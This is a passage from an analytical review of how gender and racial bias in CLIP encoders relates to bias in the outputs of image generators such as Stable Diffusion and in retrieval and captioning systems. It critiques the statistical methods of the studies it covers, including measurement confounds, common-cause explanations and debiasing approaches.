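The profession prompts show this more clearly. In versions 2.0 and 2.1, the text embeddings have no masculine lean (the similarities are 0.85784 for feminine and 0.85783 for masculine), yet the pictures lean masculine by about as much as before. This result contradicts the claim in both papers that the trend holds for all datasets and models.

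The profession test may be flawed, though. Inserting "female" or "male" moves every later word one place along. If the test compares the embeddings place by place, it mostly compares different words, which could hide a small difference due to gender. That might be why the similarities are so much lower than for captions, where one word replaces another. The average could also hide opposite biases if "nurse" is closer to the feminine version and "firefighter" to the masculine one.

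In another test, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia gave version 2.0 the same three prompts, about a person looking at falling balloons, with 1,000 different starting noises. The text similarities were 0.981 for feminine and 0.982 for masculine, and the DINO similarities of the pictures were 0.557 and 0.625. The noise prediction network either greatly magnified a tiny difference in the text or had a masculine default of its own, but we can't determine which from these measurements.

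### Objects that the prompt doesn't mention

The same study also calculated, for each object in the images, the share of its appearances that came from masculine prompts, adjusted for the number of prompts. A score of 1 means that the object appeared only with masculine prompts, and 0 only with feminine ones. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, with prompts from the caption collection Flickr30k, "baseball team" scored 0.91, "salad" 0.22 and "family" 0.11. Clothing was more lopsided, with bow ties at 1 and bikinis at 0.01.

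They also examined whether such objects were connected to words in the prompt. They used the cross-attention weights to map the part of the picture where each word had the most influence. An object counted as "guided" if one of these areas covered at least 70% of it. Then they tested whether the mix of objects differed by gender.

The study found a difference in objects the prompt had not named, whether guided or not. For objects the prompt had named, it found no significant difference in most collections. The exception was COCO, which supplied 51,219 of the prompt sets, far more than any other collection. Small differences are easier to detect in large samples, so the other collections may have shown no significant difference partly because they were smaller.

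No single word accounts for the unguided objects, which include tennis courts for men and plain backdrops for women. Once the network has begun to draw a woman, it probably fills the rest of the picture with things that surrounded women in its training pictures, without much guidance from the text. But every location receives some information from every word, so a low weight doesn't rule out an influence from the encoder. These prompts also state the person's gender. The vectors for "woman" and "man" should differ, and the study doesn't separate the legitimate part of that difference from an association between women and salads.

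### A generator that takes its instructions from CLIP

CLIP has a far more direct role in Wolfe and Caliskan's experiment in *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI* (2022). They used VQGAN, a network that composes pictures from a learned vocabulary of image components and does not read prompts. CLIP steered it by scoring how well each unfinished picture matched the prompt.

Wolfe and Caliskan started with the portraits in the Chicago Face Database, which also supplied the faces for the hypodescent study, and used the prompt "an American person". They tracked skin tone by measuring the average brightness of a 50-by-50-pixel square on the forehead. The system lightened the skin of people of all races. For Black people, brightness rose by 35% after 80 steps of a 200-step run. Without a starting photograph, the system produced White people with blonde hair.

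In this system, only CLIP links the word "American" to an appearance, so if the prompt lightens the faces, the association must come from CLIP. This makes the experiment stronger evidence that bias passes from the encoder to the images than a correlation between two sets of scores would be.

It is less clear how much of the lightening is due to the prompt. VQGAN might brighten any portrait, particularly since the team used a version trained on artworks (the versions trained on photographs often left out eyes or noses). Running the same portraits with the prompt "a person" would show how much the word "American" adds. The percentage also depends on the starting brightness, so a larger percentage for darker skin doesn't by itself mean a larger change. On a scale from 0 to 255, an increase of 28 is a 35% rise for a forehead with a brightness of 80, but only a 17.5% rise for one with a brightness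 of 160.

The paper's embedding tests only partly match the generated images. CLIP associated photographs of White people more strongly than those of Asian or Latino people with words like "we" and "our", as opposed to "they" and "other" (effect sizes 0.46 and 0.45). There was no difference between White and Black people (−0.01), although the published brightness figure concerns Black people. For "a photo of someone who is patriotic", however, White people scored higher than Black people (0.52). Whether encoder bias and output bias agree therefore depends on which words the tester chooses.

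This method of generating images uses CLIP's image encoder at every step, so the result does not carry over to Stable Diffusion. Later measurements of Stable Diffusion also show that skin tones can become darker instead of lighter. Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2026), in *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion’s Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, generated images of people with 93 stigmatised identities and found skin tones 13.53% darker in SDXL than in earlier versions. All of these versions use CLIP text encoders.

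A White default persists in newer generators. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) classified over 96% of the people generated by Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 as White. The study measured only output bias.

### Searching for pictures and words

Ghate and colleagues found the highest published agreement between encoder bias and output bias, an average correlation of 0.83 over 114 analyses. Their outputs are search results. In the search direction called "text-to-image", the system selects existing pictures rather than generating new ones.

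Take one of their experiments. They start with 1,000 photographs of Black women, some of them blends of two people. For each photograph $w$, they calculate how much closer it is to 25 very positive words than to 25 very negative ones:

$$\frac{\text{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\text{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)}{\text{SD}_{x\in A\cup B}\cos(w,x)}$$

This is the encoder's score for that photograph. Next, the model retrieves the 500 closest words from a list of about 20,000, and the team averages human ratings of how positive those words are to get the output score. The team then calculates the rank correlation between the two scores over the 1,000 photographs.

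Both scores come from the same kind of cosine similarity, so a correlation of 0.83 mainly means that the 50 words are a good guide to the 500.

The correlation also compares photographs within one group. The photographs of Black women with the most negative associations retrieve the most negative words, which could be true even if CLIP's associations for Black women and White women were the same on average. The evidence of a difference between groups comes from the averages across the models, where Black women had the most negative associations (−1.43 on a standardised scale) and Asian women the most positive (1.21), with White men and White women near 0.45.

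Of the 114 analyses, 42 are baselines that don't test for bias, such as checking whether positive pictures retrieve positive words. Leaving them out makes almost no difference, because the four bias experiments have average correlations of 0.78, 0.78, 0.81 and 0.91.

Ghate and colleagues argue that the result is not trivial because the correlation varies between groups. It fell to 0.51 for Asian men in one experiment with BLIP-2, the largest departure they discuss. This variation does indicate how consistently a model represents different groups, but the correlation is still not a test of whether bias survives further processing.

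Their claim that larger models propagate more bias is weaker. It rests mainly on two CLIP models, with about 150 million and 430 million parameters. In the baseline with positive and negative content, the correlations were 0.88 for the larger model and 0.80 for the smaller. For photographs of White women, they were 0.88 and 0.78. A larger model may have less noisy embeddings, which would make two measurements of the same association agree better even if the association were no stronger.

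### Training a new system on top of CLIP

Ramos and colleagues studied systems with further training between CLIP and the output. They measured bias in 29 CLIP models, then trained captioning and question-answering systems using only ten of them, chosen because they performed about equally well on a general test but differed in bias.

Each system joined CLIP's image encoder to Phi-3, a language model. The team froze both and trained only a small connecting network, which translates CLIP's image vectors into a form Phi-3 can use. All ten systems had the same training data and settings, so they differed mainly in which CLIP model they used.

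They then compared encoder bias with output bias in 28 ways, varying the measure, the task and the social group. The strongest correlation was 0.61, between a measure of ethnic bias in CLIP and a measure of skin-tone bias in the trained system. Its p-value was 0.06, and none of the 28 correlations was statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

With only ten systems, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would miss it about seven times in ten. A nonsignificant result is therefore only weak evidence that encoder bias has no effect.

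The encoder and output measures also differ from each other more than they do in the retrieval study. One encoder measure, for example, is how much better CLIP finds the right caption for pictures of one group than for pictures of another. One output measure is how easily a classifier can guess a person's gender from the wording of the generated captions. A model could do badly on one of these and well on the other without contradiction.

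Even for the encoder alone, a single bias score is a poor summary. Ramos and colleagues divided a set of photographs into clusters such as sports, music and guitars, and ranked all 29 CLIP models by gender bias within each. The model with the fourth-lowest bias across all photographs had the highest bias on photographs with guitars. Since the ranking can change this much between kinds of photograph, an overall score is unlikely to predict a system's behaviour on a particular task or a generator's response to a particular prompt.

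The team suggests that the correlations are missing because training made the systems more alike, leaving little variation for the original bias to correlate with. All ten connecting networks had to produce vectors suited to the same language model. To check this explanation, the team compared which pairs of photographs each model represents as similar. The average agreement between two models rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 after it, and its standard deviation fell from 0.017 to 0.003.

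Ramos and colleagues infer that CLIP's original bias is largely irrelevant to the finished system, but the correlations only concern differences between CLIP models. If all ten models linked kitchens with women to the same degree, and all ten systems fully inherited that link, the correlation would not show it. The systems' convergence could mean that they all end up with the same bias, some of which could come from what the CLIP models have in common.

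Wolfe and Caliskan's *American == White* shows that bias in a model's embeddings can be only loosely related to bias in its output. They asked BLIP, another model of text and images, whether the people in the face database were American. It answered yes for 97% of White people, 68% of Black people, 61% of Latino people and 3% of Asian people. In BLIP's embeddings, the test with "we" and "they" put Latino people furthest from White people (0.65, against 0.51 for Asian people), which would have wrongly predicted that BLIP would answer yes least often for Latino people. The test with "patriotic" put Asian people furthest away (0.56), which matched BLIP's answers. With only three groups to compare, it is easy to find one embedding test that fits the output.

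### Which of these does a diffusion model resemble?

The main difference between the retrieval study and the captioning study is what stands between CLIP and the output.

| System | What it takes from CLIP | What else shapes the output |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | both encoders, unchanged | only the collection it searches |
| VQGAN steered by CLIP | both encoders, unchanged | the pictures VQGAN is able to produce |
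| Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 | the text encoder, unchanged | a noise prediction network trained on captioned pictures |
| Captioning and question answering | the image encoder, unchanged | a connecting network trained on captioned pictures, and a language model |

The first two systems act directly on CLIP's similarity scores, so any association in those scores affects the output almost by definition.

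Stable Diffusion is closer to the captioning systems. It never calculates the similarity between the prompt and the picture, and its noise prediction network can learn an association with "nurse" that differs from CLIP's. The correlation of 0.83 is therefore very weak evidence about Stable Diffusion.

The captioning result doesn't fully apply to Stable Diffusion either. In the captioning systems, every connecting network had to adapt to the same frozen language model. Stable Diffusion has no frozen component on the output side, so its network could adapt to its particular text encoder in any way that worked. The training pictures may still have a similar effect, because two networks that learn to reproduce the same pictures from the same captions will probably come to resemble each other even if their text encoders differ.

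A study of vision models by Angelina Wang and Olga Russakovsky, cited by Ramos and colleagues, found that bias from a model's original training affected the final model only if the new training data were scarce or themselves biased. Stable Diffusion's training data are plentiful for common words, but the counts by Friedrich and colleagues show that they are far from balanced, so we can't dismiss the encoder on the basis of this finding. The finding also fits the expectation that the encoder matters most for words that were rare in the diffusion network's training data.

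Among these studies, the comparison of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 2.0 and 2.1 comes closest to a direct test. A much smaller bias in the text encoder came with a similar bias in the images, which suggests that the noise prediction network is the larger source of the masculine default for "person". This is one comparison between generators that differ in several ways, so I would not put much weight on it for other words.

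### When CLIP also judges the pictures

Comparing the encoder's bias with the output's bias requires measuring each independently. If CLIP also classifies the people in the generated pictures, its own associations can create agreement between the two measurements.

Suppose that a share $q$ of the people in a set of pictures are women. The classifier correctly labels a share $a$ of the women as women, and wrongly labels a share $b$ of the men as women. It will then report the share

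$$m=aq+b(1-q)$$

Now suppose a generator draws exactly as many women as men for every job. CLIP associates nursing with women, so it may mistake some men in scrubs for women, and it may likewise mistake some women in firefighting gear for men. With invented error rates, the result looks like this:

| Job | True share of women | $a$ | $b$ | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 50% | 99% | 10% | 54.5% |
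| firefighter | 50% | 90% | 1% | 45.5% |

The study would report a nine-point gap between the jobs, in the same direction as CLIP's text associations, even though the pictures contain no gap. Using more pictures wouldn't help, because the error is the same in each batch.

The example is plausible because the CLIP model that Yasser and colleagues tested labelled most female doctors as nurses, and the same association could cause the reverse error.

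Studies avoid the problem by measuring the output with something other than CLIP. Wolfe and Caliskan used pixel brightness. Avoiding CLIP was particularly important for them because VQGAN had optimised the pictures to score well with CLIP. Friedrich and colleagues used the FairFace classifier, though they warn that it may also be biased. A different classifier can still get the counts wrong, but its mistakes are less likely to match CLIP's text associations. Cropping the picture to the person removes clues in the surroundings but leaves others, such as a uniform.

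A team that has to use CLIP can correct for its errors. It can label a sample of pictures by hand, estimate $a$ and $b$ separately for each job, and solve for the true share:

$$q=\frac{m-b}{a-b}$$

For the nurses above, this gives $(0.545-0.10)/(0.99-0.10)=0.5$. The correction needs each job's own error rates, because rates averaged over all jobs would leave most of the false gap in place.

*Stable Diffusion Exposed* compared the finished pictures using CLIP's image encoder, DINO and other measures, and the direction of the bias sometimes depended on the measure. By DINO's measure, the neutral pictures were closer to the masculine ones than to the feminine ones in all 15 combinations of generator and prompt collection. By CLIP's, they were closer to the feminine ones in six of those combinations, which were COCO and Flickr30k with every version of Stable Diffusion. Those two collections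 supplied about 93% of the prompt sets. With Flickr30k and version 2.1, for example, CLIP's similarities were 0.823 for feminine and 0.813 for masculine, while DINO's were 0.544 and 0.555.

The claim that neutral prompts consistently produce more masculine pictures holds when the pictures are measured with CLIP, but fails on most of the prompts when they are measured with DINO. The two networks respond to different features of a picture, and neither set of numbers is a count of men and women, so the disagreement does not mean that CLIP was wrong and DINO right.

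CLIP can also distort a comparison before anyone classifies a picture. Friedrich and colleagues used it to find pictures of each occupation in LAION-5B, and they acknowledge that its bias may have affected the selection. A search that drops pictures below a certain CLIP score may miss more male nurses than female ones, just as a CLIP-based filter on training pictures may. The training data would then look more stereotyped than they are, and the generator would seem to have amplified the stereotype less than it did. The team set the cut-off low to limit this effect. Choosing pictures by the words in their captions would avoid using CLIP for the search, although LAION had already used CLIP to filter the collection.

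## Whether training data explains both biases, and what generators without CLIP show

CLIP and Stable Diffusion both learned from captioned web pictures, so any agreement between the encoder's bias and the output's bias could come from that training data, even when a study measures the output without CLIP.

### Two explanations and what they predict

If bias propagates, it follows a single path from the training data through the encoder to the images. CLIP would learn from web data to associate nurses with women, its vector for "nurse" would carry that association into the noise prediction network, and the network would generate images of women.

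If the training data is only a common cause of the bias in CLIP and the bias in the pictures, then it biases the pictures through the noise prediction network, and CLIP's own bias doesn't affect them.

Both mechanisms can operate at once. The table shows what we would expect if only one of them did.

| Situation | All bias comes through the encoder | The data is only a common cause |
|---|---|---|
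| A job leans female in the encoder | more women in the pictures | more women in the pictures |
| Two jobs have the same share of women in the network's training pictures but different leans in the encoder | different shares of women | the same share of women |
| The network learns from balanced pictures but has a biased encoder | skewed pictures | balanced pictures |
| Two networks learn from the same skewed pictures, one with a biased encoder and one with a neutral one | skewed only with the biased encoder | equally skewed |

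Many published results concern only the top row, where the predictions are the same. For example, *LightFair* reports that the more a job's text embedding favours one gender, the stronger the gender bias in the pictures. It concludes that the text encoder introduces bias and the noise prediction network amplifies it. That may be right, but a common cause would produce the same correlation.

*MoESD* (2024) draws a similar conclusion from a map of the text embeddings of 16 jobs, the eight most male-biased and the eight most female-biased in the Fair Diffusion study. A clear boundary separates the two groups in both OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP. But an encoder that had learned nothing about gender might also separate them if most of the male-biased jobs are manual trades and most of the female-biased ones involve care or office work.

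Kuchlous and colleagues tested the third row by training a small generator on balanced pictures. It produced somewhat skewed pictures, but it used neither CLIP nor web pictures.

### How much of the bias the data accounts for

Testing the common-cause explanation requires knowing how often each word appears with women and with men in the training data. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* provides these counts for a public collection of 400 million captioned web pictures. That collection is related to LAION-5B, the larger one used to train Stable Diffusion.

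The researchers ran a person detector on the 376 million pictures they could download, then trained a classifier to label each person's apparent gender. The classifier was right 95% and 90% of the time on two other collections. Of the nearly 200 million people it labelled, about 42% were men and 35% were women. The rest were unclear, or the detector had put people of different genders in one box.

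Next, they took about 2,600 words for jobs, social roles and personal traits. For each word, they found the pictures whose captions contained it, kept those that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share showing women. They compared these shares with two measures of model bias. For CLIP, they measured how much closer the word's text embedding was to pictures of women than to pictures of men. For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, they aimed for 100 usable pictures per word and calculated the share showing women.

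| Model | Pictures used to test CLIP | Correlation with the data | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | from LAION-400M | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | from two other collections | 0.75 and 0.80 | 0.57 and 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 | – | 0.80 | 0.64 and 0.63 |

$R^2$ is the share of the variation between words that a straight-line fit to the data explains. The paper's summary is that direct co-occurrences in the data linearly explain 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion.

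The 60–70% is a share of the variation between words, so it doesn't show that the data causes that much of the bias and the models add the rest. $R^2$ is unaffected by any difference between the training and generated pictures that is the same for every word, so a general tendency to draw men would not change it. Suppose women appear in 60%, 40% and 20% of the training pictures for three words, and in 45%, 25% and 5% of the generated pictures. $R^2$ would be 1, because the data accounts for all of the variation between the words, although the generator draws 15 percentage points fewer women for each. The unexplained 30–40% includes errors in the counts and labels as well as anything the models add.

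The results are also compatible with both causal diagrams. If all of Stable Diffusion's bias came through CLIP, and CLIP had learned it from the web, the web data would still predict the bias in the pictures.

What the numbers do show is how closely the encoder and the pictures could agree without any causal link between them. Call the data $D$, the encoder's bias $E$ and the bias in the pictures $P$. If the data is their only connection and the relationships are linear, then

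$$r_{EP}=r_{DE}\,r_{DP}$$

where each $r$ is a correlation. With 0.84 for the encoder and 0.80 for the pictures, this gives 0.67. Many researchers would take a correlation of 0.67 as good evidence of propagation, but shared data alone could produce it.

A better statistic is the partial correlation, which removes the part that the data accounts for:

$$r_{EP\cdot D}=\frac{r_{EP}-r_{DE}\,r_{DP}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{DE}^2)(1-r_{DP}^2)}}$$

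If the encoder and the pictures had a correlation of 0.80, the partial correlation would be 0.39. The researchers compared the data with each model but not the models with each other, so the actual correlation between the encoder and the pictures is still unknown. Calculating it should take fairly little work, since they have released the generated pictures. It would require OpenAI's text encoder, which Stable Diffusion 1 uses, rather than the study's OpenCLIP models, which were trained on LAION-400M.

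A positive result would still not be conclusive, because LAION-400M is only a stand-in for Stable Diffusion's training data, and imperfect counts would leave some correlation between the encoder and the pictures even if the training data were the only link between them.

The data also explains some of CLIP's errors better than others. Men appeared with crime-related words 57% more often than their share of the pictures would predict, which fits the higher rate of crime labels for men in the original CLIP paper. White people appeared with these words 22% less often than expected, yet White faces received the most crime labels in that paper's test. OpenAI's private training data may differ from LAION's on this point. The cause may also have been CLIP's difficulty in recognising White people as White, which a count of crime words would not show.

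### Differences between CLIP's training sets

If encoders get their bias from data, CLIP models with different training data should differ in bias. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) tested this on 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets, in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*. (Ghate also led the retrieval study with the average correlation of 0.83.) They ran 26 tests on each model, each measuring whether one group was closer to pleasant content and further from unpleasant content than another group.

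They then fitted a regression that predicted the effect sizes from the training set, the amount of data, and the network's type and size. Only the training set had a significant effect. Effect sizes were 0.35 higher for models trained on OpenAI's data than for models trained on CC12M, whose makers replaced names with a generic word for a person. The difference from CC12M was 0.33 for LAION's data and 0.61 for a family of datasets that a neural network had filtered for quality.

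These scores measure more than social bias. Eight of the 26 tests compare flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons, where a high score may only mean that the model has learned ordinary human preferences. In the gender tests, a positive score means that women have the more pleasant associations. The study therefore supports the claim that training data affects the encoder's associations, but it provides little evidence about occupational stereotypes, such as those of nurses and engineers, or about hair.

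Stable Diffusion 1 combines a text encoder trained on OpenAI's data with a noise prediction network trained on LAION's, so the common-cause explanation requires the two collections to contain similar associations. The similar figures for the two collections are indirect evidence that they do, at least on average and for pleasantness.

### The bias amplification paradox

A generator that simply learned from its data should be about as biased as the data. Stable Diffusion at first appears more biased, which would make CLIP a possible additional source of bias. Seshadri and colleagues investigated this apparent amplification by comparing pictures they generated of 62 occupations with training pictures from LAION.

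For each occupation, they sampled 500 training pictures whose captions named the job. With $G$ as the percentage of women in the generated pictures and $T$ as the percentage in the training pictures, they defined amplification as

$$A=|G-50|-|T-50|$$

Women made up 25% of the training pictures of engineers but only 10% of the generated ones, an amplification of 15 percentage points. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, amplification averaged 12.57 points across all prompts and occupations, excluding occupations whose majority gender changed between the training pictures and the generated ones.

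But the prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", never mentioned gender, while 59.5% of the captions did. Captions were also more likely to mention gender when the person's gender was unusual for the job. For mechanics, 68% of the pictures of women had a caption with a gender word, compared with 30% of the pictures of men.

Suppose the training data contains 100 pictures of female mechanics and 400 of male mechanics, so 20% show women. At these rates, 32 of the pictures of women and 280 of the pictures of men have captions without gender words, so women appear in only about 10% of the pictures with such captions. A generator that reproduced this share exactly would draw women about 10% of the time when asked for "a mechanic". Compared with the overall figure of 20%, it would seem to have halved the share of women, even though it had added no bias.

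The same effect appears for engineers. Among training pictures of engineers, women made up 40% of those with gender words in the caption and 10% of those without. Women also made up 10% of the generated pictures, so the 15-point amplification disappears when the comparison uses only training pictures without gender words in the caption.

Seshadri and colleagues made another correction by choosing the captions most similar to each prompt. This matters for words with several meanings, such as "president", which in captions often means the head of a company or club, whereas Stable Diffusion tends to draw a head of state. They measured similarity with a different language model, Sentence-BERT, to avoid importing the bias of Stable Diffusion's own text encoder.

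| Training captions used in the comparison | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| all captions that name the job | 12.57 points | 12.07 points |
| only captions without gender words | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| only captions similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| similar captions without gender words | 4.35 | 3.59 |

The two corrections together removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification. The rest depended heavily on the prompt. In version 1.4, it was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of".

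Finally, the researchers used the training captions themselves as prompts. Amplification fell to 0.68 points, but this figure is misleadingly low because many of the captions state the person's gender, and Stable Diffusion depicted the stated gender 98% of the time. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points, which is better evidence that the generator largely reproduces its training data.

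The same problem may affect the amplification that Friedrich and colleagues found in Fair Diffusion. They searched LAION for pictures that matched a neutral phrase, so their results could include women whose captions called them "female firefighters". If such captions cause part of the amplification, CLIP accounts for less of it.

The encoder could still affect the output even when the output matches the training data. CLIP's bias might push some jobs away from an even split and others towards it, with little effect on the average. CLIP might also supply part of the skew that the network would otherwise have learned from its own data. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate CLIP's contribution, and that OpenAI's private training data makes this harder. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) examines only how the gender of generated lawyers changes with the sampling settings. It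 doesn't estimate the bias in LAION-5B, so it avoids the mismatch between captions and prompts.

### Gender bias in newer generators

Newer generators rely less on CLIP, which gives another way to examine its role. The largest audit of them is *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, by four of the five researchers who annotated LAION-400M. It covers FLUX.1, its faster version FLUX.1-schnell, two sizes of Stable Diffusion 3.5, and the medium version of Stable Diffusion 3. All five belong to families that combine CLIP with T5, so the audit doesn't test generators without CLIP.

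The prompts covered 1,405 everyday activities, 737 places, 500 objects and 575 occupations, and never stated the person's gender, as in "a person who is baking". About 2.3 million pictures were left after the team removed those without a recognisable man or woman and those that showed both.

| Group of prompts | Average share of women |
|---|---|
| nursing jobs | 96% |
| baby care | 88% |
| crafts | 85% |
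| laundry | 68% |
| car maintenance | 8% |
| football | 2% |
| construction jobs | 1% |

Occupations gave the most extreme results. The team compared 365 of them with official figures for the US workforce. Among jobs in which most US workers are men, the generators increased the male majority in 79% to 88% of jobs, depending on the model. Among jobs with a female majority, they increased it in 41% to 63%. However, this comparison uses the workforce rather than the training data, and a generator can exaggerate real differences by faithfully copying web pictures that already exaggerate them.

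The ranking of prompts from most male to most female was also very similar across the five generators. Similar training data would explain this, but so would similar text encoders, and all five generators use T5 and CLIP.

A smaller audit, *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025), tested SDXL, which uses only CLIP encoders, and Stable Diffusion 3, which adds T5. SDXL scored 0.752 for gender bias and Stable Diffusion 3 scored 0.730. For prompts about professions, the scores were 0.907 and 0.861. Stable Diffusion 3 was slightly less biased, but the audit used only 100 prompts and the generators differ in many other ways, so we can infer little about the effect of the encoders.

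CLIP can still affect gender in generators where it has a secondary role. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) steers the gender and race of people in FLUX.1-dev by changing only the CLIP vector that summarises the prompt, leaving T5 unchanged. If the network responds to gender in that vector, an unintended gender bias in CLIP's summary of "a nurse" could also affect the image. However, the signal that the method deliberately adds may be much stronger than the bias in a neutral prompt's vector.

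### Language models as text encoders

*Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compares generators that use CLIP and T5 with generators that use language models. The researchers tested eight systems on 1,024 prompts, with ten pictures per prompt. The prompts ranged from a bare job title to a long description. The researchers did not score any trait that a prompt specified.

Their bias score, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how far the people in the pictures are from an even spread across the categories of gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, and averages the four results. The table gives the scores for six of the systems according to two AI judges.

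| Generator | Text encoder | Judge: InternVL3 | Judge: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | CLIP and T5 | 0.823 | 0.808 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | CLIP and T5 | 0.806 | 0.748 |
| FLUX.1-dev | CLIP and T5 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | CLIP and T5 | 0.842 | 0.886 |
| SANA 1.5 | Gemma 2 (language model) | 0.862 | 0.859 |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL (language model that accepts images) | 0.867 | 0.897 |

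The other two systems, FLUX.2 and OmniGen2, also use language models. Park and colleagues conclude that generators with language models are consistently more biased. "Consistently" is too strong, because SANA 1.5 scored lower than FLUX.1 Kontext when GPT-4o was the judge, and lower than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (0.685 versus 0.699) when the researchers divided age into different categories. The score also combines four traits, so a higher total does not necessarily mean more gender bias. But the results do show that removing CLIP is not enough to make the pictures balanced.

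Park and colleagues also studied how a language model might pass on its own bias. These generators often give the language model both the user's text and a system prompt, a fixed instruction such as one to describe the scene in more detail. They found that removing the system prompt weakened the gender associations in the text embeddings for neutral job prompts.

This is closer to a causal test than comparing generators would be, because the rest of the system stays the same. The effect on the pictures was small and inconsistent. With the researchers' main judge, the gender score fell from 0.925 to 0.917 for Qwen-Image and rose from 0.906 to 0.916 for SANA 1.5. With InternVL3 as the judge and bare job titles, the score rose slightly for Qwen-Image and fell for SANA 1.5. Weakening the associations in the embeddings therefore did little to change the gender balance, though removing the instruction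 did not eliminate those associations.

Park and colleagues also had the language model turn its internal representation of a neutral prompt back into text, and checked whether the demographic traits in that text matched those of the people in the picture. They matched 64% of the time, which the researchers see as a sign that bias arises in the text stage and passes into the pictures. But if 70% of the texts and 70% of the pictures were male, their genders would match 58% of the time even if the two were unrelated. Without such a baseline, it is hard to tell how strongly the 64% supports the researchers' conclusion.

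### What replacing CLIP would and would not test

Generators without CLIP also produce biased pictures, so CLIP is not necessary for bias. It may still contribute to the bias of Stable Diffusion 1.

The replacement encoders aren't neutral either. A language model can learn from text alone that people write "she" more often about nurses, and T5 may have learned this from its training text. If a developer replaced CLIP with an equally biased language model, the pictures could stay just as skewed even if all their bias came through the encoder. To separate propagation from a common cause, a study would need an encoder with much less gender bias, not just a different design.

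Newer generators also differ from Stable Diffusion 1 in their training pictures, their captions, the design of their noise prediction networks and their later tuning. Any of these could raise or lower the bias. Auditing more pictures can't separate their effects, because even 2.3 million pictures from five generators provide a comparison of only five systems.

A cleaner experiment would train the same noise prediction network several times on the same captioned pictures, changing only the text encoder. One version could use CLIP, another T5, and a third a CLIP encoder with as much gender information about jobs removed as possible. If all three drew similar shares of women for each job, the training pictures would be the main cause, but if the shares followed the encoders' gender biases, the encoders would matter. No such experiment on gender bias seems to have been published, probably in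 part because training a large generator repeatedly is expensive.

Swapping the encoder in a finished generator takes less computation but limits which encoders can be used. Stable Diffusion's noise prediction network was trained on the vectors of one particular encoder, so it can't use vectors from T5 without further training. A modified version of the original encoder can work if its vectors stay similar enough. *SANER* (2024) replaces the CLIP text encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a debiased version and has people label the gender of the figures in the new pictures. The noise prediction network stays the same, so any systematic change in the gender balance must come from the new encoder.

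## What happens to the images when the text encoder is changed

To make generators fairer, developers of debiasing methods have often altered a prompt's vectors without changing the noise prediction network, then counted the men and women in the new pictures. Each attempt also tests whether bias in the text encoder reaches the images.

The developers' method for choosing the new vectors determines how much we can infer about the origin of the bias from a change in the images' gender balance. They can neutralise the encoder by removing only its gender lean, or compensate by adjusting the vectors until the images are gender-balanced, wherever the imbalance came from.

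The table shows the difference for a generator that draws women in 90% of its pictures of nurses. The numbers are invented and based on the assumption that the encoder and the noise prediction network each add a fixed amount to the log-odds of drawing a woman.

| Source of the imbalance | Original vectors | Neutral vectors | Compensating vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| encoder only | 90% | 50% | 50% |
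| both equally | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| network only | 90% | 90% | 50% |

Neutral vectors give a different result in each row, while compensating vectors always give 50%. The 50% result shows that changing the text vectors can change the gender of the people in the images, but not that the bias began in those vectors. Most published methods compensate at least in part.

### Moving a prompt to the midpoint

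*LightFair* comes fairly close to neutralising the encoder. The researchers began by measuring bias on both sides of the noise prediction network in Stable Diffusion. Let $t$ be CLIP's text embedding of a neutral prompt such as "Photo portrait of a nurse", and let $t_m$ and $t_f$ be the embeddings of the same prompt with "male" or "female" added. Let $v$, $v_m$ and $v_f$ be the average CLIP embeddings of the pictures that the generator makes from these three prompts. With $s$ as the cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity), the two measures are

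$$D_{\text{text}}=|s(t,t_m)-s(t,t_f)|$$

$$D_{\text{image}}=|s(v,v_m)-s(v,v_f)|$$

For the six jobs tested, the image measure was larger than the text measure. *LightFair* therefore claims that the noise prediction network amplifies the encoder's bias.

The comparison doesn't support this, because the two measures have different scales. Kuchlous and colleagues' similarities for "nurse" give a text difference of 0.022. Suppose the embeddings of "male nurse" and "female nurse" are 0.04 apart. The text difference is then 55% of its maximum, which it would reach if "nurse" and "female nurse" had the same embedding. Now suppose the average pictures of male and female nurses are 0.15 apart, and 70% of the pictures for the neutral prompt show women. The image difference is then about 0.06, nearly three times the text difference but only 40% of its own maximum. On these partly invented numbers, the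 network would have weakened the lean, even though the larger image difference makes it look amplified.

The paper also argues that the network has little bias of its own, because it generates people of the right gender when the prompt specifies one. But a network that does this can still generate mostly men when the prompt doesn't specify gender.

The correction itself is better evidence. The researchers fine-tuned the text encoder with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The main term in their training loss is the spread of the distances between the neutral text embedding and the average picture of each gender. For two genders this is

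$$\ell_o=\tfrac12\,|s(t,v_m)-s(t,v_f)|$$

which is zero when "nurse" is equally far from the pictures of male and female nurses. A second term asks that "male nurse" match its pictures as well as "female nurse" matches its own, and a third keeps the neutral embedding close to the pictures in general. The researchers also used the prompt to pick out the person in each picture, so that desks and doors would have less influence on the averages.

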